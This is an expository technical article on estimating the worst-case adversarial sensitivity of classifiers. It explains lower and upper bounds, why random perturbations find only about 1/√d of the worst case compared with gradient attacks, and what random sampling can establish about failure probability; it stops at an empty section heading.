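# Random Sampling and Gradient Attacks as Estimates of Worst-Case Adversarial Sensitivity

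## What worst-case sensitivity is and what an attack can prove about it

Worst-case adversarial sensitivity is the largest change in a system's output that any small change to its input can cause. The system can be anything that takes numerical input and returns a measurable output, such as an image classifier, one unit inside a neural network or a neuron in an animal's visual cortex. Interest in this sensitivity grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning system gets them wrong. These alterations can reduce a good image classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing.

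For most systems, nobody can calculate the worst case exactly. Researchers estimate it by making many small changes to an input, some chosen at random and some using the system's derivatives, and recording the largest effect. This estimate may be smaller than the true worst case, but it cannot be larger.

### Sensitivity, perturbations and budgets

Write f for the system, x for an input and f(x) for the output, taken here to be a single number. A perturbation δ is a change added to the input, and the budget ε is the largest size it may have. The sensitivity at x is then

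S(x, ε) = max |f(x) − f(x + δ)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, used essentially this definition to compare recording sites in monkeys' visual cortex with units in trained networks. They averaged S(x, ε), the maximum over perturbations at each image, across many images to get one figure per site. Adding more images makes the average more precise, but it doesn't correct the error if the experimenter has underestimated the maximum at every image.

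The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. Two common norms are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. In a grey image of four pixels, each with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size 0.2. Brightening only one pixel by 0.2 has the same ℓ2 size, but its ℓ∞ size is 0.2. An ℓ∞ limit therefore restricts each pixel separately, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the total change and lets an attacker concentrate it in one pixel.

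A budget means very little without its norm, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of a change to a real image can be very different. If all d numbers in an image change by the same amount, the ℓ2 size is that amount times √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 size of up to 48.7. Changing one pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 size of only 1.73, because each of its three colour channels changes by 1.

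Neither norm matches human perception or covers everything a real attacker might do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that the norms are still useful because they make the question precise and because a system that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

### The gradient

The gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x), is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input number. It points in the direction that increases the output fastest per unit of ℓ2 length. For a small enough perturbation δ, the change in output is close to ∇f(x)·δ, the sum of each derivative times the change in its input number.

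That approximation gives a formula for the worst case, which *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states for any norm. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the most damaging perturbation lies along the gradient and changes the output by ε times the gradient's ℓ2 length. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's derivative, and changes the output by ε times the sum of the derivatives' absolute values.

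Suppose the four-pixel image goes into the system f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ + 4x₄. The gradient is (2, −1, 2, 4) everywhere, with ℓ2 length 5 and absolute sum 9. With ε = 0.1, the sensitivity is 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm, which the perturbation (0.04, −0.02, 0.04, 0.08) achieves, and 0.9 under the ℓ∞ norm. These values are exact because f is linear. A neural network is nonlinear, so its gradient changes from point to point and the formula only approximates its sensitivity over a finite budget. The approximation was fairly accurate in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

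### Lower bounds from trials, upper bounds from proofs

Suppose the experimenter does not know the formula for f and can only try perturbations, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2. The sensitivity is therefore at least 0.2, since the maximum over a set cannot be smaller than the value at one of its members. Brightening all four pixels by 0.05 also uses the whole budget and changes the output by 0.35, which raises the lower bound L to 0.35. The true sensitivity S is 0.5, so the tightness ratio L/S is 0.7, but the experimenter cannot know that. A thousand more trials with smaller effects would not show that S is 0.35, because an untried perturbation might have a larger effect.

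A perturbation's measured effect is a lower bound on worst-case sensitivity, however the perturbation was found. Guo and colleagues had no access to the gradients of monkeys' neurons, so they computed perturbations on a surrogate model, an artificial network fitted to the neurons' recorded responses, and showed the resulting images to the monkeys. The surrogate was imperfect, which made the perturbations weaker than they might have been, but the neurons' responses to them still give a lower bound.

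The argument requires accurate readings of the output. If readings are noisy, two readings of the same image will differ, so the average absolute difference will be above zero even when the perturbation has no effect. Guo and colleagues dealt with this by using the surrogate to predict beforehand whether each response would rise or fall, and counting changes in the wrong direction as negative. This can understate the average change but does not systematically overstate it.

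An upper bound U must hold for every perturbation within the budget, including those nobody tried. In the linear example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that |∇f·δ| is at most the length of the gradient times the length of δ, which is at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Since one perturbation reaches 0.5, the lower and upper bounds are equal, and S is exactly 0.5.

For neural networks the corresponding tool is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K such that the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs, so S(x, ε) ≤ Kε. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains why K equals the largest gradient length anywhere on a convex domain. K is still hard to find, because locating the steepest point is another worst-case search. An upper bound on K is easier to compute. The constant of a chain of functions is at most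 the product of their constants, so multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound, though often a loose one.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports two bounds on the local Lipschitz constant of one network. Gradient ascent near the input gave a lower bound of 22, and multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gave an upper bound of 37. Only the upper bound can support a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the output by more than a stated amount.

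Statistical extrapolation does not solve this problem. The CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), samples gradient lengths at random points near x and fits a distribution to the largest ones to estimate the maximum. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built cases where the estimate is badly wrong.

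Exact answers are scarce because the problem is computationally hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. No method can do it efficiently for all such networks unless P = NP. Particular networks may be much easier, but in general a researcher should expect to end up with an L, perhaps a U, and a gap between them.

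### Why the bound changes direction for classifiers

A classifier's final output is a label, so work on classifiers usually reports how small a perturbation can change that label, rather than S. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) defines the smallest fooling perturbation as the least size at which the label becomes wrong. If an attack fools the classifier with a perturbation of some size, that size is an upper bound on the smallest fooling size.

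The four-pixel system's output on the grey image is 3.5. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label when the output is above 3.2 and a wrong one otherwise. Darkening all four pixels equally changes the label at an ℓ2 size of about 0.086, while moving directly against the gradient changes it at 0.06. The poorer search underestimates the sensitivity and overestimates the distance to a wrong label, and both mistakes make the system look more robust than it is.

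Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. If an attack produces errors on 40% of the inputs, robust accuracy is at most 60%. It may be lower, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of the rest. Proofs provide a lower bound. Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, place robust accuracy between the share of inputs proven robust and the share still classified correctly under attack.

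| Quantity | A successful attack shows that it is | A proof over all perturbations shows that it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity S(x, ε) | at least this large | at most this large |
| Smallest fooling perturbation | at most this large | at least this large |
| Robust accuracy | at most this high | at least this high |
| Adversarial error (1 − robust accuracy) | at least this high | at most this high |

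The last row covers papers that report error instead of accuracy. For example, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) correctly describes adversarial examples as proving lower bounds, since it is bounding error.

The interval can be narrow, or so wide that it is almost useless. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, using a method meant to make proofs easier. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the network correctly classified 68.38% of test images under a strong set of attacks, and 65.20% had certificates, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about three percentage points. Another of their networks, trained only to resist attacks, did better under attack, at 72.41%. Its certified accuracy was roughly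 zero because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This second network may well be the more robust of the two, but the attacks cannot prove that it is, and the failed proofs are not evidence that it isn't.

### Access and search are different things

Descriptions of attacks often fail to separate the experimenter's access, meaning what they could see of the system, from how they chose what to try next. An experimenter with white-box access sees the system's parameters and gradients, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. Usage of these terms varies. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, includes the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, and uses "gray-box" for everything between white-box and black-box. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports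 that researchers have used the same words for slightly different settings.

The second is search. In random sampling, the experimenter draws perturbations without using the results of earlier ones and records the largest effect. In an optimised search, the experimenter uses earlier results or gradients to choose the next perturbation. The standard example is the gradient attack, which follows the derivative of the output towards more damaging perturbations. It needs white-box access to the system under attack or to a surrogate.

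An experimenter without gradients can still do better than sampling at random. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses only a classifier's scores. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to that of its nearest rival, and repeats from the best image so far. Each proposed change is random, but the search as a whole is optimised, and on standard benchmarks it sometimes succeeded more often than white-box gradient attacks. CLEVER, by contrast, uses the network's gradients but evaluates them at randomly chosen points. How near L comes to S depends on the quality of the search, which the label "black-box" does not specify.

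### When the maximum matters and when the average does

Someone who profits from a system's mistakes will search for the inputs that cause them. For a spam filter or a malware detector, the relevant quantity is therefore the maximum sensitivity, even if damaging perturbations are rare, because the attacker needs only one and does not choose at random. Carlini and colleagues also advise against counting on an attacker's ignorance, because designers cannot reasonably expect to keep the workings of a defence secret.

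When no adversary chooses the inputs, perturbations come from sensor noise, dust on a lens or image compression, and users experience the average effect. The average is much easier to measure than the worst case. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws usually give a good estimate of the mean, but the largest effect among them may be far below the maximum.

Random testing can be inadequate even when no one is attacking, if a single failure would be very harmful. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate search might find it, and if a powerful search fails, there is good reason to think that chance will not produce a failure either. However, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a test with a fixed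 attack is informative only to the extent that one would expect the attack to find failures where they exist. Finding a damaging perturbation also does not show how often ordinary noise would produce one, and estimating that frequency requires random sampling.

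## Why random directions fall short of the worst case

Random sampling gives a valid lower bound on sensitivity, but in high dimensions the bound is usually far too low. If the function is close to linear within the budget, the angle between a random direction and the gradient determines the shortfall, which depends mainly on the input dimension d.

### A single random draw

Let g be the gradient of f at x, and suppose f is linear over the whole budget. A perturbation δ then changes the output by g·δ = ‖g‖‖δ‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and g. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the worst-case change is ε‖g‖. A random perturbation of size ε has |cos θ| times that effect, so |cos θ| is the tightness ratio of a single draw.

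A symmetry argument gives the typical size of cos θ. If the first axis points along the gradient, cos θ is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d. The root-mean-square value of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and a random perturbation typically changes the output by about ε‖g‖/√d.

For the four-pixel image of the previous section, 1/√d is one half. The worst case there was 0.5, and a random perturbation of the same size typically changes the output by 0.25. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so 1/√d is 0.26%. The average of |cos θ| is slightly lower, 0.21%, so one random perturbation changes the output by about 0.2% of the worst case on average. Nearly all of a random perturbation's length lies in directions perpendicular to the gradient, where it has no effect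 on a linear function.

Drawing from the surface of the ball of radius ε is almost equivalent to drawing from its interior, because in 150,528 dimensions fewer than one interior draw in a million has length below 0.9999ε.

Some theory supports the assumption of linearity. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random weights and inputs of length √d. They proved that, with high probability, the gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than √d, unless the network is exponentially wide. The output and the gradient's length are both around 1, so a step of roughly that length along the gradient is enough to change the output's sign. A random step of the same length would change the output by only about 1/√d. Trained networks can behave differently. Bubeck and colleagues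 point out that some networks trained on adversarial examples resist one-step attacks but fail under multi-step attacks, which would be odd if those networks were linear at that scale.

Random sampling can do even worse where the gradient is zero, as at the peak of a smooth response, because the change in output there depends on the square of the perturbation. If the function curves in only one direction, a random draw produces a fraction cos²θ of the worst-case change, which averages 1/d, or 0.0007% for the large image.

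### The best of many draws

An experimenter normally takes many draws and keeps the largest effect. How much this helps depends on how often |cos θ| is much larger than usual. *Local and global expansion in random geometric graphs* (2022) gives the exact probability density of cos θ at a value t, which is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). For large d, this is very close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, so values many times larger than 1/√d are extremely rare.

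The directions within a given angle of the gradient form a spherical cap, a round patch on the surface of the sphere. *Testing thresholds for high-dimensional sparse random geometric graphs* (2021) includes a simple bound on the size of such caps. The chance that a random direction has |cos θ| of at least τ is at most

4 exp(−τ²d/2).

With N draws, the chance that any of them reaches τ is at most N times this. It stays small until exp(−τ²d/2) is about 1/N, which happens when τ = √(2 ln N / d). The best of N draws therefore finds a fraction of about √(2 ln N / d) of the worst case. This formula slightly overestimates the fraction. For a million draws on the large image, it gives 1.35%, while the exact distribution gives about 1.3%.

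*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an equivalent result in terms of quantiles. The most damaging fraction ρ of random directions have a cosine of at least about Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the top one in a million, Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is 4.75 and the minimum cosine is about 1.2%.

By the cap bound, a million random draws have less than one chance in two million of reaching even 2% of the worst case. Increasing the number of draws, N, helps little because the fraction reached grows with the square root of log N. Doubling that fraction requires raising N to the fourth power, from a million draws to 10^24.

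*Smoothed Analysis of Moore-Penrose Inversion* (2010) proves that |cos θ| is at least τ with probability at least √(2/πd) · (1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2). For τ = ½ and d = 150,528, this lower bound is about 10^−9,406. Integrating the exact density gives nearly the same number, so reaching half the worst case would take on the order of 10^9,400 draws.

Random sampling gets closer to the worst case on smaller images, but still falls far short. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the largest sensitivity among a million random directions is about 9% of the worst case.

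| | 4 numbers | 3,072 numbers (CIFAR-10) | 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fraction found by one draw (root mean square) | 50% | 1.8% | 0.26% |
| Fraction found by the best of a million draws | over 99.9% | about 9% | about 1.3% |
| Draws needed to reach half the worst case | 2 or 3 | more than 10^193 | on the order of 10^9,400 |

These fractions apply to a linear function with one output under an ℓ2 budget. They do not depend on the gradient's length, so random directions fall short of the worst case by the same proportion whether the function is very sensitive or very insensitive.

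### When the budget limits each pixel

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst-case change in output is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. If the experimenter instead tosses a coin for each pixel value to decide whether to move it up or down by ε, many of the contributions cancel. The root-mean-square change is then ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the ordinary length of the gradient, so the typical fraction of the worst case is ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁.

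If all the derivatives have the same absolute size, this ratio is again 1/√d. A perturbation then achieves half the worst case only if 75% of the pixel values move the right way and 25% move the wrong way. Coin tosses almost never produce that split, because with 150,528 tosses, the share that move the right way is typically within about 0.13 percentage points of 50%.

The ratio is larger when a few derivatives dominate, and it reaches 1 when the output depends on a single pixel value. In the four-pixel example it is 5/9, so a random choice of signs typically gives 56% of the worst case. The quantity (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)² measures how many pixel values effectively share the gradient, and the typical fraction is 1 divided by the square root of this quantity. In the example, the quantity is 3.24 out of a possible 4. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses an effective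 dimension of this kind, ranging from 1 to d, to describe the angle between the gradient and its vector of signs.

Taking N draws helps here by at most the same factor as before, about √(2 ln N). Drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε, instead of always using the full ±ε, reduces the estimate by a further factor of √3.

Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the √d result to Gaussian noise and to uniform noise under a range of norms. For a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, the noise needed to change a label is about √d times the distance to the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes). The condition on the weights matters because a classifier that relied on one pixel would not have this √d factor under an ℓ∞ budget.

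### When the system has several outputs

Some systems return many numbers, like a classifier with a score for each of 1,000 classes. The experimenter may want the largest change in the whole list of outputs, measured by its ℓ2 length. The Jacobian J then replaces the gradient. J is a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each input number, and each entry is the derivative of its row's output with respect to its column's input.

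Every matrix maps a set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by a fixed factor called its singular value. If a perturbation has component α_k along the k-th input direction, and σ_k is that direction's singular value, the change in output has length √(Σ α_k² σ_k²), as *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) sets out. The worst perturbation of length ε lies entirely along the direction with the largest singular value, σ₁, and changes the output by εσ₁. For a random perturbation of the same length, each α_k² averages ε²/d, so the mean-square change is ε²/d times the sum of the squared singular values.

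Dividing the random effect by the worst one gives a typical fraction of √(r_s/d), where

r_s = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The quantity r_s is the stable rank of J. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines it the same way, as the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) divided by the squared spectral norm (the square of the largest singular value). It is at least 1 and at most the ordinary rank. It is close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest, and it equals k when k singular values are equal and the others are zero.

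If the four-pixel system has a second output, x₁ + 2x₂, the rows of its Jacobian are (2, −1, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 0, 0). These rows are perpendicular, so the singular values are their lengths, 5 and √5. The ordinary rank is 2, but the stable rank is (25 + 5)/25 = 1.2. A random draw typically achieves √(1.2/4), or 55%, of the worst case, compared with 50% with one output.

A system with 1,000 outputs cannot have a stable rank above 1,000. On the large image, a typical random draw therefore finds at most 8% of the worst case, and it comes near that only if all 1,000 singular values are about equal, which is unlikely in practice. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that empirical studies have found low-rank structure and outlying singular values in the Jacobians of trained networks. With a stable rank of 10, a typical draw would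 find 0.8% of the worst case, and the best of N draws would find at most about (√r_s + √(2 ln N))/√d, which is 2.2% for a million draws.

Two systems with the same worst case can therefore give quite different results under random sampling, and sampling may even rank systems in the wrong order. The stable rank also depends on how the experimenter scales the inputs and outputs. Small errors in the Jacobian barely change it, but *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix can change its stable rank drastically. Rescaling some of the inputs or outputs multiplies the Jacobian in this way.

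### Searching a random subspace

The same geometry determines how large a perturbation must be to change a classifier's label. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the input. Moving straight towards it takes a perturbation of size r, while moving in a random direction takes one of size r/|cos θ|, which is typically around √d times as large.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this for linear classifiers. They measured random robustness as the largest noise size at which no more than a chosen share of random perturbations change the label. With that share set at 1%, random robustness is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the average distance to the boundary. They then trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in 784-pixel images of unit length. Deliberate perturbations changed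 its label at an average size of 0.08, and random noise at 0.97, which is 12 times as large. For two classifiers with curved boundaries, based on polynomials of degree two and three, the ratios were 11 and 10.

A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases between testing one random direction and searching all of them. They picked m random directions and looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier among all combinations of those directions, which form a random subspace of dimension m. When m = 1, the search is limited to a single random direction, and when m = d, it covers every possible perturbation.

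Their theorem for linear classifiers states that the smallest fooling perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times the smallest one overall, because projecting the gradient onto the subspace keeps, on average, m/d of its squared length. The ratio lies between √ζ₁ · √(d/m) and √ζ₂ · √(d/m) with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)p, where L is the number of classes, p is a small number that the user chooses, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and p but not on d. With p = 0.05, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m is at least 250. For a single direction, the ratio can be anywhere from 0.31√d to 33√d. The upper bound is so large because a random direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

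Fully searching even a small random subspace is far better than drawing directions at random. If m is 1% of d, the smallest fooling perturbation in the subspace is ten times the overall minimum, so the search finds 10% of the worst-case sensitivity, compared with 1.3% for a million random draws on the large image. Setting √(m/d) equal to √(2 ln N/d) shows that N random draws find about as much sensitivity as a full search of a random subspace with 2 ln N dimensions. For a million draws, that is 28 dimensions. If the function is linear, searching them takes only 28 measurements, one along each axis of the subspace.

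### Curved boundaries

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues added a condition on curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they fit the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R.

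The √(d/m) rule still holds, with slightly wider constants, if

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d),

where r is the distance from the input to the boundary in question. The condition applies to the boundary with each competing class, except for classes so far away that they cannot affect the result. It does not apply to the corners where several boundaries meet, which can be sharp even for a linear classifier. Under this condition the ratio lies between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times √(d/m), with a probability of at least 1 − 4(L + 2)p.

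This requirement is strict. For m = d/100, the radius of curvature must be about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction on the large image, it must be more than 750,000 times that distance, even before allowing for ζ₂. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the rule worked well in experiments. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 inputs each, with m from d/4 down to d/100. The measured ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m). Individual results varied more for small images, where 1% of d is only a handful of dimensions.

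This agreement is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the experimenters found both distances by searching, so each is an upper bound on the true distance, though errors of similar proportion would cancel in the ratio. Second, they did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They instead inspected two-dimensional slices of the boundaries and found them nearly flat away from the corners.

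In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) have since measured boundary curvature in the full input space of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The boundaries curved considerably less within random subspaces than within subspaces built from damaging directions, which may help explain why the rule for random subspaces works as well as it does. In ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near an input also tended to curve away from it, so random directions would reach it even farther from the input than they would reach a flat boundary. Training on adversarial examples made the boundaries flatter.

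Paiton and colleagues also found that an image can have many damaging directions. For each test image they computed up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, and the distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next. But even 50 such directions span a small part of the 3,072-dimensional input space, so a random perturbation typically has only √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length inside their subspace.

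### Random noise larger than the attack

An experimenter might try to make up for random sampling's weakness by using bigger perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, a paper they revised in 2024, examined how well this works. Their first theorem concerns an input at distance r from a flat boundary. If one draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R, with R at least r, the chance that a draw changes the label is at most

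½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For any fixed ratio of R to r, this bound falls exponentially as d grows. With perturbations up to ten times the distance to the boundary, it is about one in ten million for CIFAR-10 images and below 10^−328 for the large image. Sutton and colleagues extended the analysis to boundaries whose slope relative to a plane is limited. The resulting bound is weaker and loosens as the permitted slope increases.

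They attacked each correctly classified image with a perturbation along the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They tried 256 lengths, up to an ℓ2 size of 5, and recorded the smallest one that changed the label. For each image where this succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball and scaled them to several multiples of the attack's size. They counted an image as fooled if any of the 2,000 changed its label. They tested two large networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained many smaller networks, each to distinguish between two classes in another data set. The table gives median test results for a selection of these two-class problems, and direct results for ImageNet.

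| Data | d | Images that the attack fooled | Of those, fooled by random draws up to 2× the attack's size | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
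| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

A simple attack fooled ResNet50 on 94.2% of the images it had classified correctly. On the same images, 2,000 random draws of up to ten times the attack's size fooled it only 2.5% of the time. Testing with random noise alone would have made the network seem very robust.

Random perturbations fell short of the worst case, as the theorem predicts, but by less than it predicts. If the boundary were flat and at the recorded distance, 2,000 draws at ten times that distance should have fooled no ImageNet images and at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but they fooled 40.57% of the CIFAR-10 images. The most likely explanation is that the attack was weak. It tried only one direction per image, so the size it recorded is an upper bound on the true distance, as Sutton and colleagues acknowledge. With a flat boundary, 2,000 draws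 would have an even chance of fooling a CIFAR-10 image if the attack were about 1.6 times longer than necessary. For an ImageNet image, the attack would have to be about 11 times longer than necessary, which is less plausible but only has to be true of a few images. Boundaries that curve towards the input could also contribute. In either case, the true gap between random and worst-case perturbations is probably wider than the ImageNet figures suggest, because a better attack would have found smaller perturbations.

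Random noise did not work well as a defence either. When Sutton and colleagues added large random perturbations to CIFAR-10 images during training, the networks lost a good deal of accuracy and remained about as easy to attack.

The 1/√d factor describes only the share of the worst case that random draws find. The worst case itself can grow with d, so higher resolution may widen the gap between random draws and the worst case for a second reason. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared the same kinds of images at different resolutions and found that adversarial examples became consistently easier to make as resolution rose. Its experiments do not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or some property of neural networks.

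### When the gap is small

Random sampling works well when the perturbation can vary in only a few independent ways, and this number may be far smaller than the number of pixels. If the experimenter allows only combinations of three fixed patterns, d is 3 and the exponent in the density of cos θ is zero. |cos θ| is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the best of 100 draws averages 99% of the worst case for a linear function.

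The gap also closes when a system with many outputs responds about equally to every input direction. If the Jacobian has d equal singular values, its stable rank is d and all perturbations of size ε do equal damage. Some networks come close to this before training. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) analyses how a deep network's random starting weights affect the spread of its Jacobian's singular values, aiming to keep them all near 1. By contrast, a trained image classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs, so it cannot respond to most input directions.

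Random noise can easily change a classifier's label if the input is very close to the boundary. In d dimensions, a random perturbation of size R moves the input about R/√d towards or away from a flat boundary, so it has a reasonable chance of crossing when the input's distance r from the boundary is no larger than that. Sutton and colleagues built an example in which most inputs are this close. They drew two classes of data from the two halves of a ball, with the decision boundary running along the flat faces where the halves meet. In high dimensions, most of a half-ball's volume lies within about 1/√d of its flat face, so the chance that random noise changes a label stays above a fixed value however large d becomes. For noise as large as the ball's radius, their formula gives a lower bound of 12% on this chance as d tends to infinity. When they moved the halves apart by a fixed distance,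 the chance fell exponentially with d.

Closeness to the decision boundary makes it easier for random sampling to detect a change of label, because a small change in the classifier's underlying score is enough to cause one. It doesn't help estimate S(x, ε), because a random perturbation still produces only about 1/√d of the largest possible change in the score.

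## What random samples can and cannot establish

Random samples reveal only a small fraction of the worst-case sensitivity, but they work well for measuring how often ordinary noise causes a failure. They can also be used to estimate the gradient's length, and several researchers have tried to extrapolate the maximum sensitivity from them.

### Bounding the probability of failure

Suppose an experimenter draws N perturbations independently from a fixed noise distribution, and the classifier labels the image correctly every time. If each perturbation has probability p of causing an error, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to 5% when p is about (ln 20)/N, or roughly 3/N. With 95% confidence, therefore, p is below about 3/N.

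*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) tested image classifiers with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image. If none of 700,000 perturbations causes a failure, the 3/N rule puts the failure probability below 4.3 in a million. This bound holds for any system in any number of dimensions, provided the draws are independent and come from the stated distribution. If some draws cause failures, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the binomial distribution, replaces the 3/N rule. For example, 10 failures in 10,000 draws put the failure probability between 0.05% and 0.18%.

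The 95% confidence level applies to each image separately. If an experimenter tests 1,000 images and each has a failure probability of exactly 3/N, about 50 of them will still show no failures in N samples.

### Why the maximum remains unknown

A low failure probability does not bound the maximum effect, because the largest effect may come from perturbations that the noise almost never produces. The experimenter can derive an upper bound on S from random samples only by assuming something about how the output behaves between the sampled points.

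Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out what follows if the decision boundary is flat. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value moves the image towards the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance r, the failure rate is μ = Φ(−r/σ), so

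r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, which is 24 times that distance.

The same formula shows that a run without failures guarantees little. On an image with 150,528 numbers, 700,000 draws without a failure imply that a flat boundary is at least 4.45σ away. The noise has a typical length of 388σ, so the run rules out errors only within about 1.1% of that length.

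Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors they could find by projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient attack that takes repeated steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. The two roughly agreed for most test images, but they can differ a lot for individual images. When they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, and an attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

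The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for any classifier. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The bound applies to the noisy copies, not the original image, and it can only show that errors are close. It gives no useful limit if the experimenter has seen no failures.

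### Estimating the gradient's length

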